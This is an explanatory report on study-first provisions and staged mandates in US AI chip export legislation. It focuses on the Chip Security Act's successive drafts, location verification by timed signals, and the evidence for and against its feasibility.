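# Study-first provisions and staged mandates in AI chip security legislation

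## Chip smuggling, location verification and the laws that wait for evidence

A study-first provision requires an agency to assess a technology before the law requires anyone to use it. Legislators use these provisions when they want a result, such as less smuggling, but do not know whether the available equipment can deliver it. A staged mandate is a legal requirement that takes effect in steps, on set dates or once set conditions are met. Both guard against a premature mandate, one that takes effect before there is good evidence that the technology works at the scale and level of security the law assumes. Both also delay the requirement, and the harm that prompted the law continues in the meantime.

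The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require companies to verify where their most advanced AI chips end up after export. Its sponsors said from the start that the technology existed, but the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the chip designer Nvidia, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls Nvidia staff telling him privately, though never in writing, that of course they could do it. A vote is a poor way to settle whether tracking is feasible, and the bill's successive drafts leave that question to the Commerce Department, though they differ on when the department takes it up and what follows from its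 answer.

### Export licences and diverted chips

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls. A company that wants to export a controlled chip needs a licence or another authorisation, such as a licence exception, which permits a class of shipments without a separate application. A licence application states where the chip is going and who will use it, and the exporter files the shipment details electronically before the goods leave. The rules also cover re-export to another country and transfer within a foreign country, and foreign resellers who break them face US penalties. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the firms that build servers around its chips are not liable for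 a later resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the goods. BIS's guidance does require them to ask questions when they see warning signs.

Diversion is the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. In an October 2026 interview with Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explained why chips are easy to divert. American firms design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them, so American officers have few chances to intercept a shipment. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data centre, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity to divert it. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit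 networks, traced active routes into China through university purchases and transshipment in South-East Asia, and examined who owns a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny.

Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, summarises a model that put the 2024 total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Tavenner cites a later estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, equivalent to the computing power of one to two leading AI supercomputers. Such models build on the cases that investigators and journalists have uncovered, and Feldgoise points out that the total depends heavily on whether the share of smuggling that remains undetected is 50% or 90%.

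BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures and visits to buyers abroad, but its budget is small and its technology is old. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald judge would still not fully close the gap. FDD Action argued in its *Action Alert* (2026), a document lobbying for the bill, that BIS cannot keep up with diversion on this scale without technical help. The bill's lead sponsors, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, made a similar case to the Commerce Secretary in a letter that Senator Cotton's office (2026) released in March, while conceding that "no tool is foolproof". They also asked the Secretary to begin requiring technical safeguards without waiting for the bill to pass. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a mandate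 by regulation, without any of the conditions that Congress might write into a statute.

### Three ways to check where a chip is

The Chip Security Act uses the term "chip security mechanism" for a technical or physical means of checking that nobody has diverted an exported chip. Location verification is any method of confirming where a chip is, and it need not involve electronics. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) named on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms when it estimated the cost of the House bill.

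In an on-site audit, an inspector visits the data centre, reads the serial numbers on a sample of the machines and compares them with the records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective, but it takes a lot of labour, and the inspector needs to know in advance which chips should be there. Fake machines can also fool inspectors. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had shown inspectors non-working replicas in place of machines that had already gone to China.

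An attestation is a formal statement by the operator that the chips are where they should be. One draft of the chip security text, on the House Rules Committee's website for amendments, would accept periodic certifications from a company with its headquarters in the United States, or from its subsidiary, on condition that the company keeps continuous and secure control of the chips. This is the cheapest check of the three and adds no independent observation. Its force comes from what the signatory stands to lose by lying, which is a great deal for a large American cloud company and very little for a shell company. (Engineers use "attestation" for something else, a chip's cryptographic proof of its own identity. In the bills' lists of checks it means the operator's statement.)

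The check by timed signal, or ping-based location verification, relies on physics. Satellite positioning is a poor fit for AI chips because, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes, GPS signals often fail to penetrate data-centre walls and are open to forgery. The alternative is a set of "landmark" servers, run by a trusted party at known addresses. A landmark sends the chip a short message, and the chip replies using a secret key unique to it, so that no other device can answer in its place. The landmark times the exchange. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond, and no signal in the fibre can go faster. Halving the round trip gives the one-way time, and so:

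maximum distance in km = 200 × one-way time in milliseconds

In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Brass and Aarne work through an example using real network measurements. A Japanese company buys a chip and installs it in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A signal between the two takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip can be at most 933 kilometres from Osaka. Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, and a signal would need at least 6.8 milliseconds each way, so the chip cannot be there.

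If the company resells the chip and the buyer installs it in Shanghai, the measured one-way time is 24.24 milliseconds and the maximum distance grows to 4,848 kilometres. A circle with that radius covers almost all of China and all of Japan. A chip still in Tokyo on a slow connection could produce the same figure, so a slow reply is only a reason to look further, although a quick one proves that the chip is near. Slow replies are common because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, which is why the real Shanghai figure is more than three times the theoretical minimum.

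Timings from several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes this method. The number of landmarks needed depends on the purpose. Brass and Aarne think several dozen at most would be enough to show that chips are outside restricted countries. AI Frontiers reports research in which good accuracy worldwide required somewhat fewer than 500.

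Someone also has to decide how strict the distance calculation should be. Some links are faster than fibre, so Brass and Aarne consider using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres a millisecond, which no link can exceed. At that speed, the Tokyo reply gives a maximum distance of about 1,400 kilometres. This puts Shanghai back within range, so an honest owner fails the test. Based on a moderate amount of experimentation, they suspect that such false alarms might occur in more than half of cases unless someone calibrates the system to local conditions. A bill that says only "location verification" leaves whoever writes the rule to choose the speed and deal with the false alarms.

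Timed signals also cannot detect diversion in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip in a crate cannot respond to a signal, and a determined, well-funded adversary can interfere with the measurement. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen found that, of the methods they assessed, only physical inspections and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. The three still think timed signals have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, and they see the method mainly as a way to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. They advise regulators to let each company choose its own form of verification at first, and to consider mandating a particular method only after a testing period.

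### Four drafting devices, and the waiver

A statute can put testing before obligation in four ways. The sample clauses in the table are invented, and all concern a duty to use location verification on exported chips.

| Device | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Required assessment | "Within one year of enactment the Secretary shall report to Congress on whether location verification works reliably on exported chips, and no rule requiring it may take effect before that report." |
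| Pilot phase | "For twelve months before any general requirement takes effect, exporters shall run location verification on 5,000 chips in at least three countries and give the Secretary the results." |
| Conditional deadline | "Exporters shall use location verification from 1 January 2029, unless the Secretary finds that no available method is reliable, in which case the date moves back one year." |
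| Sunset clause | "This section expires five years after enactment unless Congress renews it." |

A required assessment is a study-first provision only if the law makes the mandate wait for it. In the assessment clause, the words after the comma impose that wait. Without them, the agency would still have to do the study, but a mandate elsewhere in the same law could take effect before the study was finished.

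A pilot phase is a limited real-world trial that the law requires before or during a wider roll-out. It can reveal what a desk study would miss, such as how often a compliant data centre with a congested network connection fails the timing test. It is less useful for predicting how well the method will work against smugglers, because they are unlikely to volunteer for the trial.

A conditional deadline is a date that takes effect, moves or lapses depending on an agency finding. An agency finding is a formal determination, such as that a technology is feasible, to which the law attaches a consequence. The wording of the deadline determines what happens if the agency doesn't act. Under the sample clause, the duty begins on 1 January 2029 even if the Secretary does nothing. If the clause instead started the duty six months after the Secretary finds a reliable method, the Secretary could keep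 it from ever beginning by doing nothing.

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It cannot stop a premature mandate from taking effect, but it can limit how long the mandate lasts. It also requires the law's supporters to assemble a majority to keep it, rather than leaving opponents to assemble one to repeal it.

A waiver is a power for an official to suspend a requirement in stated circumstances: "The Secretary may suspend this requirement for up to 180 days where national security so requires." Like the four devices, it softens a mandate, but those devices write the timetable, or the evidence the requirement must wait for, into the statute itself. A waiver leaves the timetable unchanged and lets an official lift a duty that already binds. No test is required first, and the official's reasons may have nothing to do with whether the technology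 works. Companies may avoid the worst effects of a premature mandate this way if the official chooses to grant a waiver.

### Five questions to put to each law

The protection this wording gives depends on details that summaries of a bill often leave out. Readers can find these details by asking five questions, which also apply to laws on medicines or shipping containers.

1. What binds, and when? A law may set one date for the agency to write a rule and a later one, or none, for companies to obey it. It also matters what starts the clock. If companies have two years from the completion of a study, every month by which the study runs late is a month added to their deadline.
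2. Who makes the finding, and by what standard? The job may go to the agency that would run the scheme or to a technical body with no stake in it. "Feasible" is a low bar, since a method that worked once in a laboratory is arguably feasible. "Reliable on 99% of chips in commercial use" is a bar that a method can fail to clear.
3. Does a negative finding stop the requirement? A law can oblige the agency to report that the technology does not work and attach no consequence to the report. The mandate then takes effect on schedule, with a document on file explaining why it should not have.
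4. What is the default outcome if the agency makes no finding? The default outcome is what the law requires if the agency stays silent or misses its deadline. Agencies miss deadlines for dull reasons, chiefly money and staff, and BIS is short of money. Depending on the drafting, silence brings the mandate into force or holds it off indefinitely.
5. Who can enforce the duty to study? Congressional committees can hold hearings and send letters. A company or a campaign group needs a court that will hear its complaint and can order the agency to act. Where neither is available or willing, "shall assess" amounts to a request.

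### How a bill's text changes in Congress

A bill's requirements can change while its name stays the same, so a statement about what the Chip Security Act requires means little without a date. Cotton introduced the Senate version, S. 1705, on 8 May 2025, and the House version, H.R. 3447, followed a week later. U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) is the original Senate text. A committee can adopt a substitute amendment, which replaces a bill's whole text but keeps its number. The House Foreign Affairs Committee did this with the House version in March 2026. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, a legislative tracking page, records the result as "Ordered to be Reported in the Nature of a Substitute", by 42 votes to 0.

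Members of Congress can also attach a bill to another one. Congress passes the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence bill, almost every year, so members add measures to it that might never get a vote of their own. In June 2026 Huizenga drafted an amendment to add a chip security section to the House's version. Its text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, opens with a required assessment. The two chambers write separate versions of the NDAA and must then agree on one. During those talks a provision can change again or drop out, often with little public record of the reason. By October 2026 the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two.

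In November 2026 the Chip Security Act (S. 1705) was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's NDAA. The bill has been with the Senate Banking Committee since its introduction. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reported that Scott, the committee's chair, signalled support on 3 December for a group of chip measures that committee members want in the final package. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text later that month.

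## The Chip Security Act in 2025: a mandate first and a study second

The Chip Security Act of May 2025 gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips and a year to study what else to require. The study did not cover location verification, so the bill required no assessment of the one technology it mandated outright.

The House and Senate versions are almost word-for-word the same, except that the Senate version gives the Defense Department a role in the study. The U.S. Congress record of the House bill lists seven members who introduced it with Huizenga, making a group of four Republicans and four Democrats.

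### The 180-day mandate

Under the main clause of the Senate text, within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary "shall require" covered chips to have location verification mechanisms before anyone exports, re-exports or transfers them within a foreign country. If the president had signed the bill on 1 January 2026, the requirement would have been due by 30 June. The clause sets no separate date for companies to comply. A Secretary might have tried to publish a rule on the last day and give exporters another year, but the clause more naturally means that exporters would already have to comply on day 180.

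The bill covers products by export classification and exempts no country or class of buyer, so a chip bound for London would need the mechanism as much as one bound for Kuala Lumpur. It also covers resales. If a Malaysian firm bought chips in 2024 and sold them to another Malaysian firm in 2027, those chips would need the mechanism before the sale. The hardware of an installed chip can't be redesigned, but *The Chip Security Act* (2025), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank that backed the bill, argues that a firmware update should allow Nvidia to locate even the chips it has already exported.

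The clause does not specify how accurate the check must be, how often it must happen or who would run the landmark servers. The bill has no waiver and no sunset clause.

A reporting duty has the same 180-day deadline and needs no new technology. A company with an export licence must promptly tell the head of BIS if it obtains credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user or has been tampered with. The Secretary may also check the location and ownership of exported chips and keep a register of them. These parts of the bill could have worked even if location verification had failed, although officials would have had less information.

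Critics objected to the deadline. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, says a major change in chip design and manufacturing takes two to three years from concept to validation. It warns that premature mandates could burden American firms with costs and add little security. Supporters answered that the chips did not need to be redesigned. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, points to Nvidia documentation showing that the processors already contain the necessary encryption key. The same article cites an IAPS estimate that deploying location verification could take as little as six months.

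The two sides' estimates were for different jobs, a new chip design and a software update, so both may be right. But even the optimistic estimate, six months, is as long as the bill gave the Secretary to write the rule, so to be ready on day 180, companies would have had to start building on the day of enactment, before the department had told them what it would accept.

Cost was a smaller problem. CSIS puts the firmware update at under $1 million and a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $25,000 per server. These are small sums for a company of Nvidia's size. The harder problem was that the network did not exist and many compliant chips would not respond to it. CSIS notes that some data centres have no outside internet connection, for security reasons, and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that fails to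 reply may just be switched off. A pilot phase could have measured how many compliant chips fail to reply on an ordinary day, but the bill did not provide for one.

### A study of everything except location

The assessment comes next in the bill, and its subject is "additional mechanisms, if any" that the department should add to location verification. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary had to examine the feasibility, reliability and effectiveness of:

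- methods that prevent people from tampering with a chip or disabling it;
- workload verification, which checks what kind of computation a chip is running;
- methods that change how a chip functions after someone has acquired it illegally;
- any other method that the Secretary considered appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

The department had to analyse the costs of each method, including any loss of performance and any new vulnerability it might introduce, and weigh them against the likely gains in compliance and in catching diversion. It also had to judge how easily someone could tamper with the method and estimate the cost of defeating it at scale.

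That last figure is the one Congress most needed for location verification. The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that software checks are easier to fake than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter smugglers, especially on large projects, because a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. The expense of doing so depends on whether each chip takes separate work or one trick works for all of them. The bill ordered this kind of estimate, but only for the other mechanisms.

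If the Secretary determined that any of the additional mechanisms were appropriate, the department would have had to require them within two years of completing the assessment. The second mandate would have arrived at most three years after enactment if the study finished on time, but could have arrived after five if the study finished two years late. If the Secretary made no such determination, exporters would have had no further duty. "Appropriate" is a loose standard, and nothing obliged the Secretary to reject a method that the study had found unreliable. Still, this is a study-first provision, because the mandate depended on an agency finding and the default was to wait. The drafters used this approach only for the more intrusive technologies, presumably because they thought location verification was ready.

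The Senate text required Commerce to carry out the assessment "in coordination with the Secretary of Defense", and to involve the Defense Department again in the report to Congress and in later annual reviews. The House text left the work to Commerce. The Defense Department could have contributed knowledge of how a hostile state attacks hardware. But in both versions the Commerce Secretary decided what was appropriate, and the Defense Department had no say over the 180-day mandate.

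The annual reviews were due to begin two years after enactment and continue for three more years. Officials would have examined new mechanisms from the preceding year and considered whether any should be added to the secondary requirements or replace them. The reviews would not have covered the location requirement, so the May text would never have required any official to report on whether location verification was working.

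### "Feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment"

The mandate required location verification to use "techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", a phrase that comes close to a test of readiness. Two redrafts that summer kept it almost unchanged.

It does not identify who decides. Since the Secretary writes the rule, the Secretary would presumably decide, with no duty to publish a finding, consult anyone or give reasons. Supporters thought industry would choose. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote that chipmakers could adopt any feasible and appropriate mechanism, potentially including on-site inspections. That would follow if the Secretary's rule simply repeated the statutory phrase and let each company choose. But inspections fit poorly with the rest of the clause, which requires chips to be "outfitted with" the mechanism, because an inspection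 is not installed on a chip. The think tank published its post on 18 July 2025, three days after the date on a redraft that replaced those words with "secured by".

The clause also does not specify the scale at which a technique has to be feasible. The Foundation for American Innovation cites a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chip that a small team built in a few weeks with software already on the market, and it puts the ping method's median accuracy at about 60 miles. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group replying to trade associations that wanted years of further review, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop". A technique that is feasible to develop is not yet one that an exporter can install on every chip it ships. The Secretary could therefore have accepted the H100 demonstration as proof of feasibility or cited the missing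 server network as a reason not to act.

"Appropriate" gives the Secretary more discretion. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that compulsory location checks would open weaknesses in the systems that the chips run. The bill required the one-year study to cover new vulnerabilities, but "appropriate" is the only word in the mandate that allows for this objection. A Secretary who took it seriously could have called timed signals feasible but inappropriate and looked for something else.

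If no technique was both feasible and appropriate, the first mandate could be read in two ways. The phrase might limit the Secretary's duty, leaving nothing to require, or it might only guide the choice of method, so that the Secretary must still require location verification by day 180. The wording favours the second reading. The drafters wrote "if any" when they described the additional mechanisms and made that later mandate conditional on a determination. The first mandate has no such words and is written as if a suitable technique exists. The problem might never have arisen, because the bill's definition of a chip security mechanism includes physical ones, and sending someone to read serial numbers was feasible long before 2025. But an inspection could satisfy the mandate only if "outfitted with" could be read broadly enough to include it.

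The bill places its duty on the Secretary, so exporters would have owed nothing until the Secretary imposed a requirement. If the Secretary had concluded that no technique qualified and issued no rule, the default outcome would have been no requirement, despite the bill's firm wording, unless Congress or a court pressed the department to act. Exporters would have been safe from a premature mandate only because the department had missed a statutory deadline, and a Secretary who met the deadline would have given them no such protection.

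The rule was due within 180 days of enactment, but feasibility was to be judged as of the date of enactment. Some environmental laws require techniques that companies still have to invent. The enactment date prevented the Secretary from doing the same, and chipmakers could have known from the first day that only existing methods counted.

But nobody had the job of finding out what was feasible on the date of enactment. The Secretary would have had to work this out months later without a study, and a company that disagreed would have had to argue about the state of a technology on a past date. The date used for the test was also fixed. If someone had demonstrated a much better method on day 100, the first mandate would not have covered it, and the department would have had to add it through the study and the second mandate, up to three years after enactment. Read literally, the clause would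 still have tied a chip exported in 2032 to the techniques of the year the bill passed. The wording excluded technology that was too new, but it also limited the mandate to the earliest and least tested generation of the methods the bill was meant to encourage.

### The July and August drafts

U.S. Congress' draft substitute of 15 July 2025 addressed many of the industry's complaints. Huizenga's staff then prepared a version for that year's defence bill. That version, U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), is dated 29 August and headed "Discussion Draft". It mostly restates the July draft in cleaner language, with a few substantive changes.

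Both drafts extend the deadline for the location rule from 180 days to one year. They make the same change to the duty to report diversion, which is harder to explain because a company does not need a year to learn how to pass on credible information. Both also still judge feasibility as of the date of enactment. The extra 185 days would have given the department more time to write its rule and companies more time to install a technique, but would not have widened the choice of techniques, because any that became feasible after enactment would not have counted.

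The drafts also list acceptable mechanisms for the first time: on-site audits, certifications by American companies, pings to landmark servers, and any other mechanism that the Secretary determines can establish a chip's location "with significant confidence".

The change from "outfitted with" to "secured by" allowed the inspections that supporters had read into the May text, which made the mandate much easier to meet. A company whose chips could not respond to a ping might have qualified through an audit, if the Secretary's rule accepted one. The confidence standard applies only to the last item on the list, so audits, certifications and pings, which are listed by name, qualify without anyone having to show that they work.

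Under new clauses, neither draft obliges the Secretary to require a hardware-based location mechanism, a feature that might impair a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a set area), or a mechanism that would undermine a chip's cybersecurity. These clauses remove the strongest objection to the timetable, because the two-to-three-year estimate concerns changes to the chip. However, they do not forbid such requirements, so a Secretary with other legal powers could still have used those powers to demand hardware. CSIS says the bill prohibits harmful features, excludes consumer products and sets a 180-day deadline. The exclusion matches the July draft and the deadline matches the May bill, but neither text contains the prohibition.

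The study comes later and has a narrower required scope. The Secretary now has two years for it and must consult the public. It no longer has to cover workload verification or methods for altering stolen chips, although the Secretary could still choose to examine them. It must now examine scalability as well as feasibility, reliability and effectiveness. That addition is useful because critics had doubted scalability, but the study still concerns improvements to location verification, on the assumption that the basic version is already in place.

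The drafters also tried to soften what follows from the study. The May bill directed the Secretary to develop requirements, while the July and August drafts call for incentives, such as faster licensing for chips that include the improvements. But both drafts keep a later paragraph that obliges the Secretary to require the improvements within two years of the assessment. Under the August wording, the same finding would have triggered both an incentive and an order to adopt a feature. The August draft also makes the order slightly easier to trigger, because it is enough that the assessment "identifies" an enhancement, whereas in May and July the Secretary had to determine that a mechanism was appropriate.

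The Secretary may waive any requirement in the text, but only in response to foreign competition. The Secretary must first issue a Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, and then determine that the rule has failed to deal with a volume of competing foreign chips large enough to undermine the law's goals. Congress must receive a detailed quantitative analysis at least seven days before the waiver takes effect. The waiver addresses the concern that buyers might turn to foreign chips that nobody tracks. Without foreign competition, the Secretary could not have used it even if location verification had produced false alarms on half of all compliant chips.

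The August text also requires only that a mechanism "permits" location verification, where the earlier texts required mechanisms to "implement" it. An exporter could arguably comply by fitting a capability that nobody ever switched on. In the annual reviews, an official would now consider whether new mechanisms should replace those "required by subsection (b)(1)", which in the August numbering is the location mandate. The official would therefore have had to compare the basic requirement with possible replacements for the first time. This change may be an accident, because subsection (b)(1) was the study in July and the drafters may have kept the old number.

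The August text was unfinished. Its assessment is due in two years, but the report on the results is due in one, a mismatch that dates from July. A bracketed note beside the Secretary's power to keep a register of chips reads, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

| Provision | May 2025 bills | July and August 2025 drafts | Effect on the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the location rule | 180 days | One year | Delays it |
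| Duty to report diversion | 180 days | One year | Delays it |
| Test for techniques | Feasible and appropriate at enactment | Same | None |
| Accepted mechanisms | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism | Adds audits, certifications, pings and others that the Secretary finds give significant confidence | Loosens it; only the last option has to meet a standard of confidence |
| Wording of the duty | "Outfitted with" mechanisms that "implement" verification | "Secured by" mechanisms; in August, one that "permits" verification | Loosens it |
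| Study of further measures | Due in one year | Due in two, with public consultation; the report is still due in one | Delays any second mandate |
| Compulsory study subjects | Include workload verification and altering stolen chips | Drop both; add scalability | Narrows the study; none for the location rule |
| Result of a positive finding | Requirement within two years of the study | Incentives, and still a requirement within two years | Unclear |
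| Annual reviews | Compare new mechanisms with secondary ones | Same in July; in August, compare them with the location mandate | August adds evidence after the rule takes effect |
| Waiver | None | Available after a Foreign Direct Product Rule falls short | Loosens it, on grounds of foreign competition |
| Hardware and kill switches | No limits | No duty on the Secretary to require them | Loosens it |

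Only two of these changes tie the location mandate to evidence. The Secretary must make a finding before accepting an unlisted mechanism, but this applies only to alternatives to the standard methods. The August reviews might have revealed a better method, but their report could have come up to a year after the rule was due and would not have required any action. The certification option also depends on a determination by the Secretary, but that one concerns the company's control over its chips. The rest of the changes gave companies more time or more ways to comply. This flexibility is valuable because a mandate that accepts an audit is much less likely to require something companies can't do, and some companies might well have preferred it to a study. But under the August text, the Secretary would still have written the rule without anyone having tested whether timed signals, or the other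 listed methods, catch diverted chips.

### What became of the August amendment

The House never voted on it. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer to the defence bill, and its *House Report 119-255*, of 9 September 2025, allowed only those printed in the report. Two of these are Huizenga's, one on defence spending by NATO members and the other on Chinese efforts to build or buy foreign ports. The House Republican Cloakroom's guide to the floor debate, *H.R. 3838*, lists the same two under his name. The House debated around 300 amendments over two days and then passed the bill by 231 votes to 196, according to Exchange Monitor's *NDAA passes House with five nuclear amendments, Senate still loitering*.

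A House version of the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, was also kept from a floor vote, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes legal briefings. That measure was at least included in the Senate's defence bill.

The July draft did not get a vote either. Congress's list of actions on the House bill has no entries between its referral to the Foreign Affairs Committee on 15 May 2025 and the committee's vote in March 2026. At the end of 2025, the May version of the Chip Security Act, with its 180-day deadline, was still the one formally before each chamber.

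## The 2025 proposal for a NIST study before any mandate

On 21 July 2025, six days after the date on the House's draft substitute, seven trade associations asked the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to consider alternatives to the Chip Security Act before calling a vote. They proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards, first review whether location verification was feasible and what standards it should meet. The committee did not vote on the bill for another eight months.

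The signatories were the Semiconductor Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Consumer Technology Association, CTIA (which represents wireless companies), the Cybersecurity Coalition, TechNet and the Technology Trade Regulation Alliance. They have a clear interest in the outcome, because chip designers would have to build and run much of any tracking system and are paid for a chip wherever it ends up. This interest is a reason to check their technical claims, several of which have held up well.

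### What the associations asked for

The associations complained that nobody had validated location verification at worldwide scale, tried it against adversaries or shown it to be reliable and secure. They wanted it formally standardised, proven highly secure and scalable, and thoroughly tested in real-world conditions, not just demonstrated in closed, controlled settings. They also warned that the system would have to cope with tens of millions of chips and servers, including those already in use, and that many data centres are "air-gapped", with little or no internet connection.

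They also wanted Congress to establish how large the smuggling problem was and whether other tools, starting with more money for export enforcement, would address it better. They wrote that a statutory technology requirement should be "a tool of last resort".

The associations wanted all of this testing done before "enactment into law", so their proposal differs from a study-first provision. A study-first provision is part of a statute, and Congress has already decided that a requirement will follow if the evidence is good enough. The associations set no deadline for NIST, did not say what error rate would count as a pass, and did not commit to supporting a mandate if the technology passed. If NIST had reported favourably, the bill's supporters would have had to start again in Congress, where the associations could have opposed them on other grounds. Exporters would have carried on as before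 if NIST had never finished.

The associations did not ask for a clause requiring NIST to report within a year and suspending the location rule until it did, although such a clause would have met most of the technical objections in the letter.

NIST was a sensible choice because it has no part in export licensing and would not be evaluating its own scheme. But the associations also wanted experts from the semiconductor industry to "jointly evaluate" the technology, which would have let companies with a stake in the findings help write them.

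The July draft had already partly addressed the air-gap objection, since audits and company certifications do not require a connection to the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, made this point in reply.

The associations called the technology untested, while its supporters called it proven. Both sides treated four separate claims as one, though good evidence for one may not establish the next. The claims are that a landmark server can send a chip a signal and time the reply, that officials can trust the reply, that the system works across a large fleet of ordinary customers' chips, and that using it reduces smuggling.

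### Sending and timing a signal

By July 2025, the H100 demonstration had shown that a chip could answer a timed signal, although Avellar and Grunewald call the demonstration "rudimentary". In December, heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own location checks in the preceding months. These used the timed signal that the bill's supporters had in mind. TechInformed adds that Nvidia planned to enable the checks first on its Blackwell chips, which have stronger security controls than the previous two generations.

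The fullest public measurements come from a more recent paper, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented five chips from cloud providers and tested whether a customer could check the provider's claims, including the machine's location. In two of their location runs, they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices at registered addresses, to time signals to the rented server. In another, the server timed its own signals to public landmarks. They then tested whether each set of timings could rule out 11 false locations around the world.

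| Location run | Landmarks used | Maximum distance from the most informative landmark | False locations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server in Sofia, timing outgoing signals | 30 | 3,168 km | 9 of 11 |
| V100 chip, timed from outside | 167 | 298 km | 11 of 11 |
| B200 chip, timed from outside | 168 | 79 km | 11 of 11 |

The B200 figure follows from the formula for timed signals. The best-placed device got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, or 0.395 milliseconds each way. At 200 kilometres per millisecond, that gives 79 kilometres. With all the devices combined, the B200's estimated location was within 44 kilometres of the data centre the provider had named, and the V100's was within 270 kilometres.

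The accuracy depended mostly on how close the landmarks were. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 kilometres from Guangzhou, so a limit of 298 kilometres around a landmark in Malaysia would rule out southern China, while a limit of 3,168 kilometres would not. The Sofia run could not even exclude Reykjavik. A mandate that relied on timed signals would therefore need landmarks near the places where smugglers operate, which would depend more on funding and host countries' consent than on new technology.

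These runs also tested an easy case. The devices timed the path to the server, and a separate test running on the chip identified the hardware. Alpay and Alpay say their method is for cooperative hosts, since anyone with physical control of the machine can cut the power or refuse to run the test.

Experts disagreed about how long it would take to turn such measurements into a working system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), published a month before the associations' letter, rates tracking by timed signals as highly feasible but two to four years away, with relatively low precision. Avellar and Grunewald class it among the methods that could be implemented in about a year. The six-month estimate that supporters quoted came from IAPS, whose 2024 paper on the method was meant only as "an initial introduction". If the longest estimate is right, both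 the 180 days in the May bill and the one year in the July draft would have been too short.

### Trusting the reply

The method depends on each chip's secret key, which American Security Fund and GeoComply (2026), in *The Chip Security Act*, describe as impossible to extract. GeoComply sells location verification and would gain customers from a mandate, and its co-author is an advocacy group. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, are less confident about the key. They point out that Nvidia did not design the security system holding the key to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, which a smuggler would have.

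Tee and Happel, the latter of the security company TamperSec, propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences. A test program makes the chip's processing units race one another to update a counter, and the order in which they finish varies from chip to chip. The manufacturer would record these "fingerprints" before sale, and a landmark would later ask the chip to reproduce one. In 480 runs on 24 rented H200 chips, a single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time, and using the better of two runs raised this to 100%.

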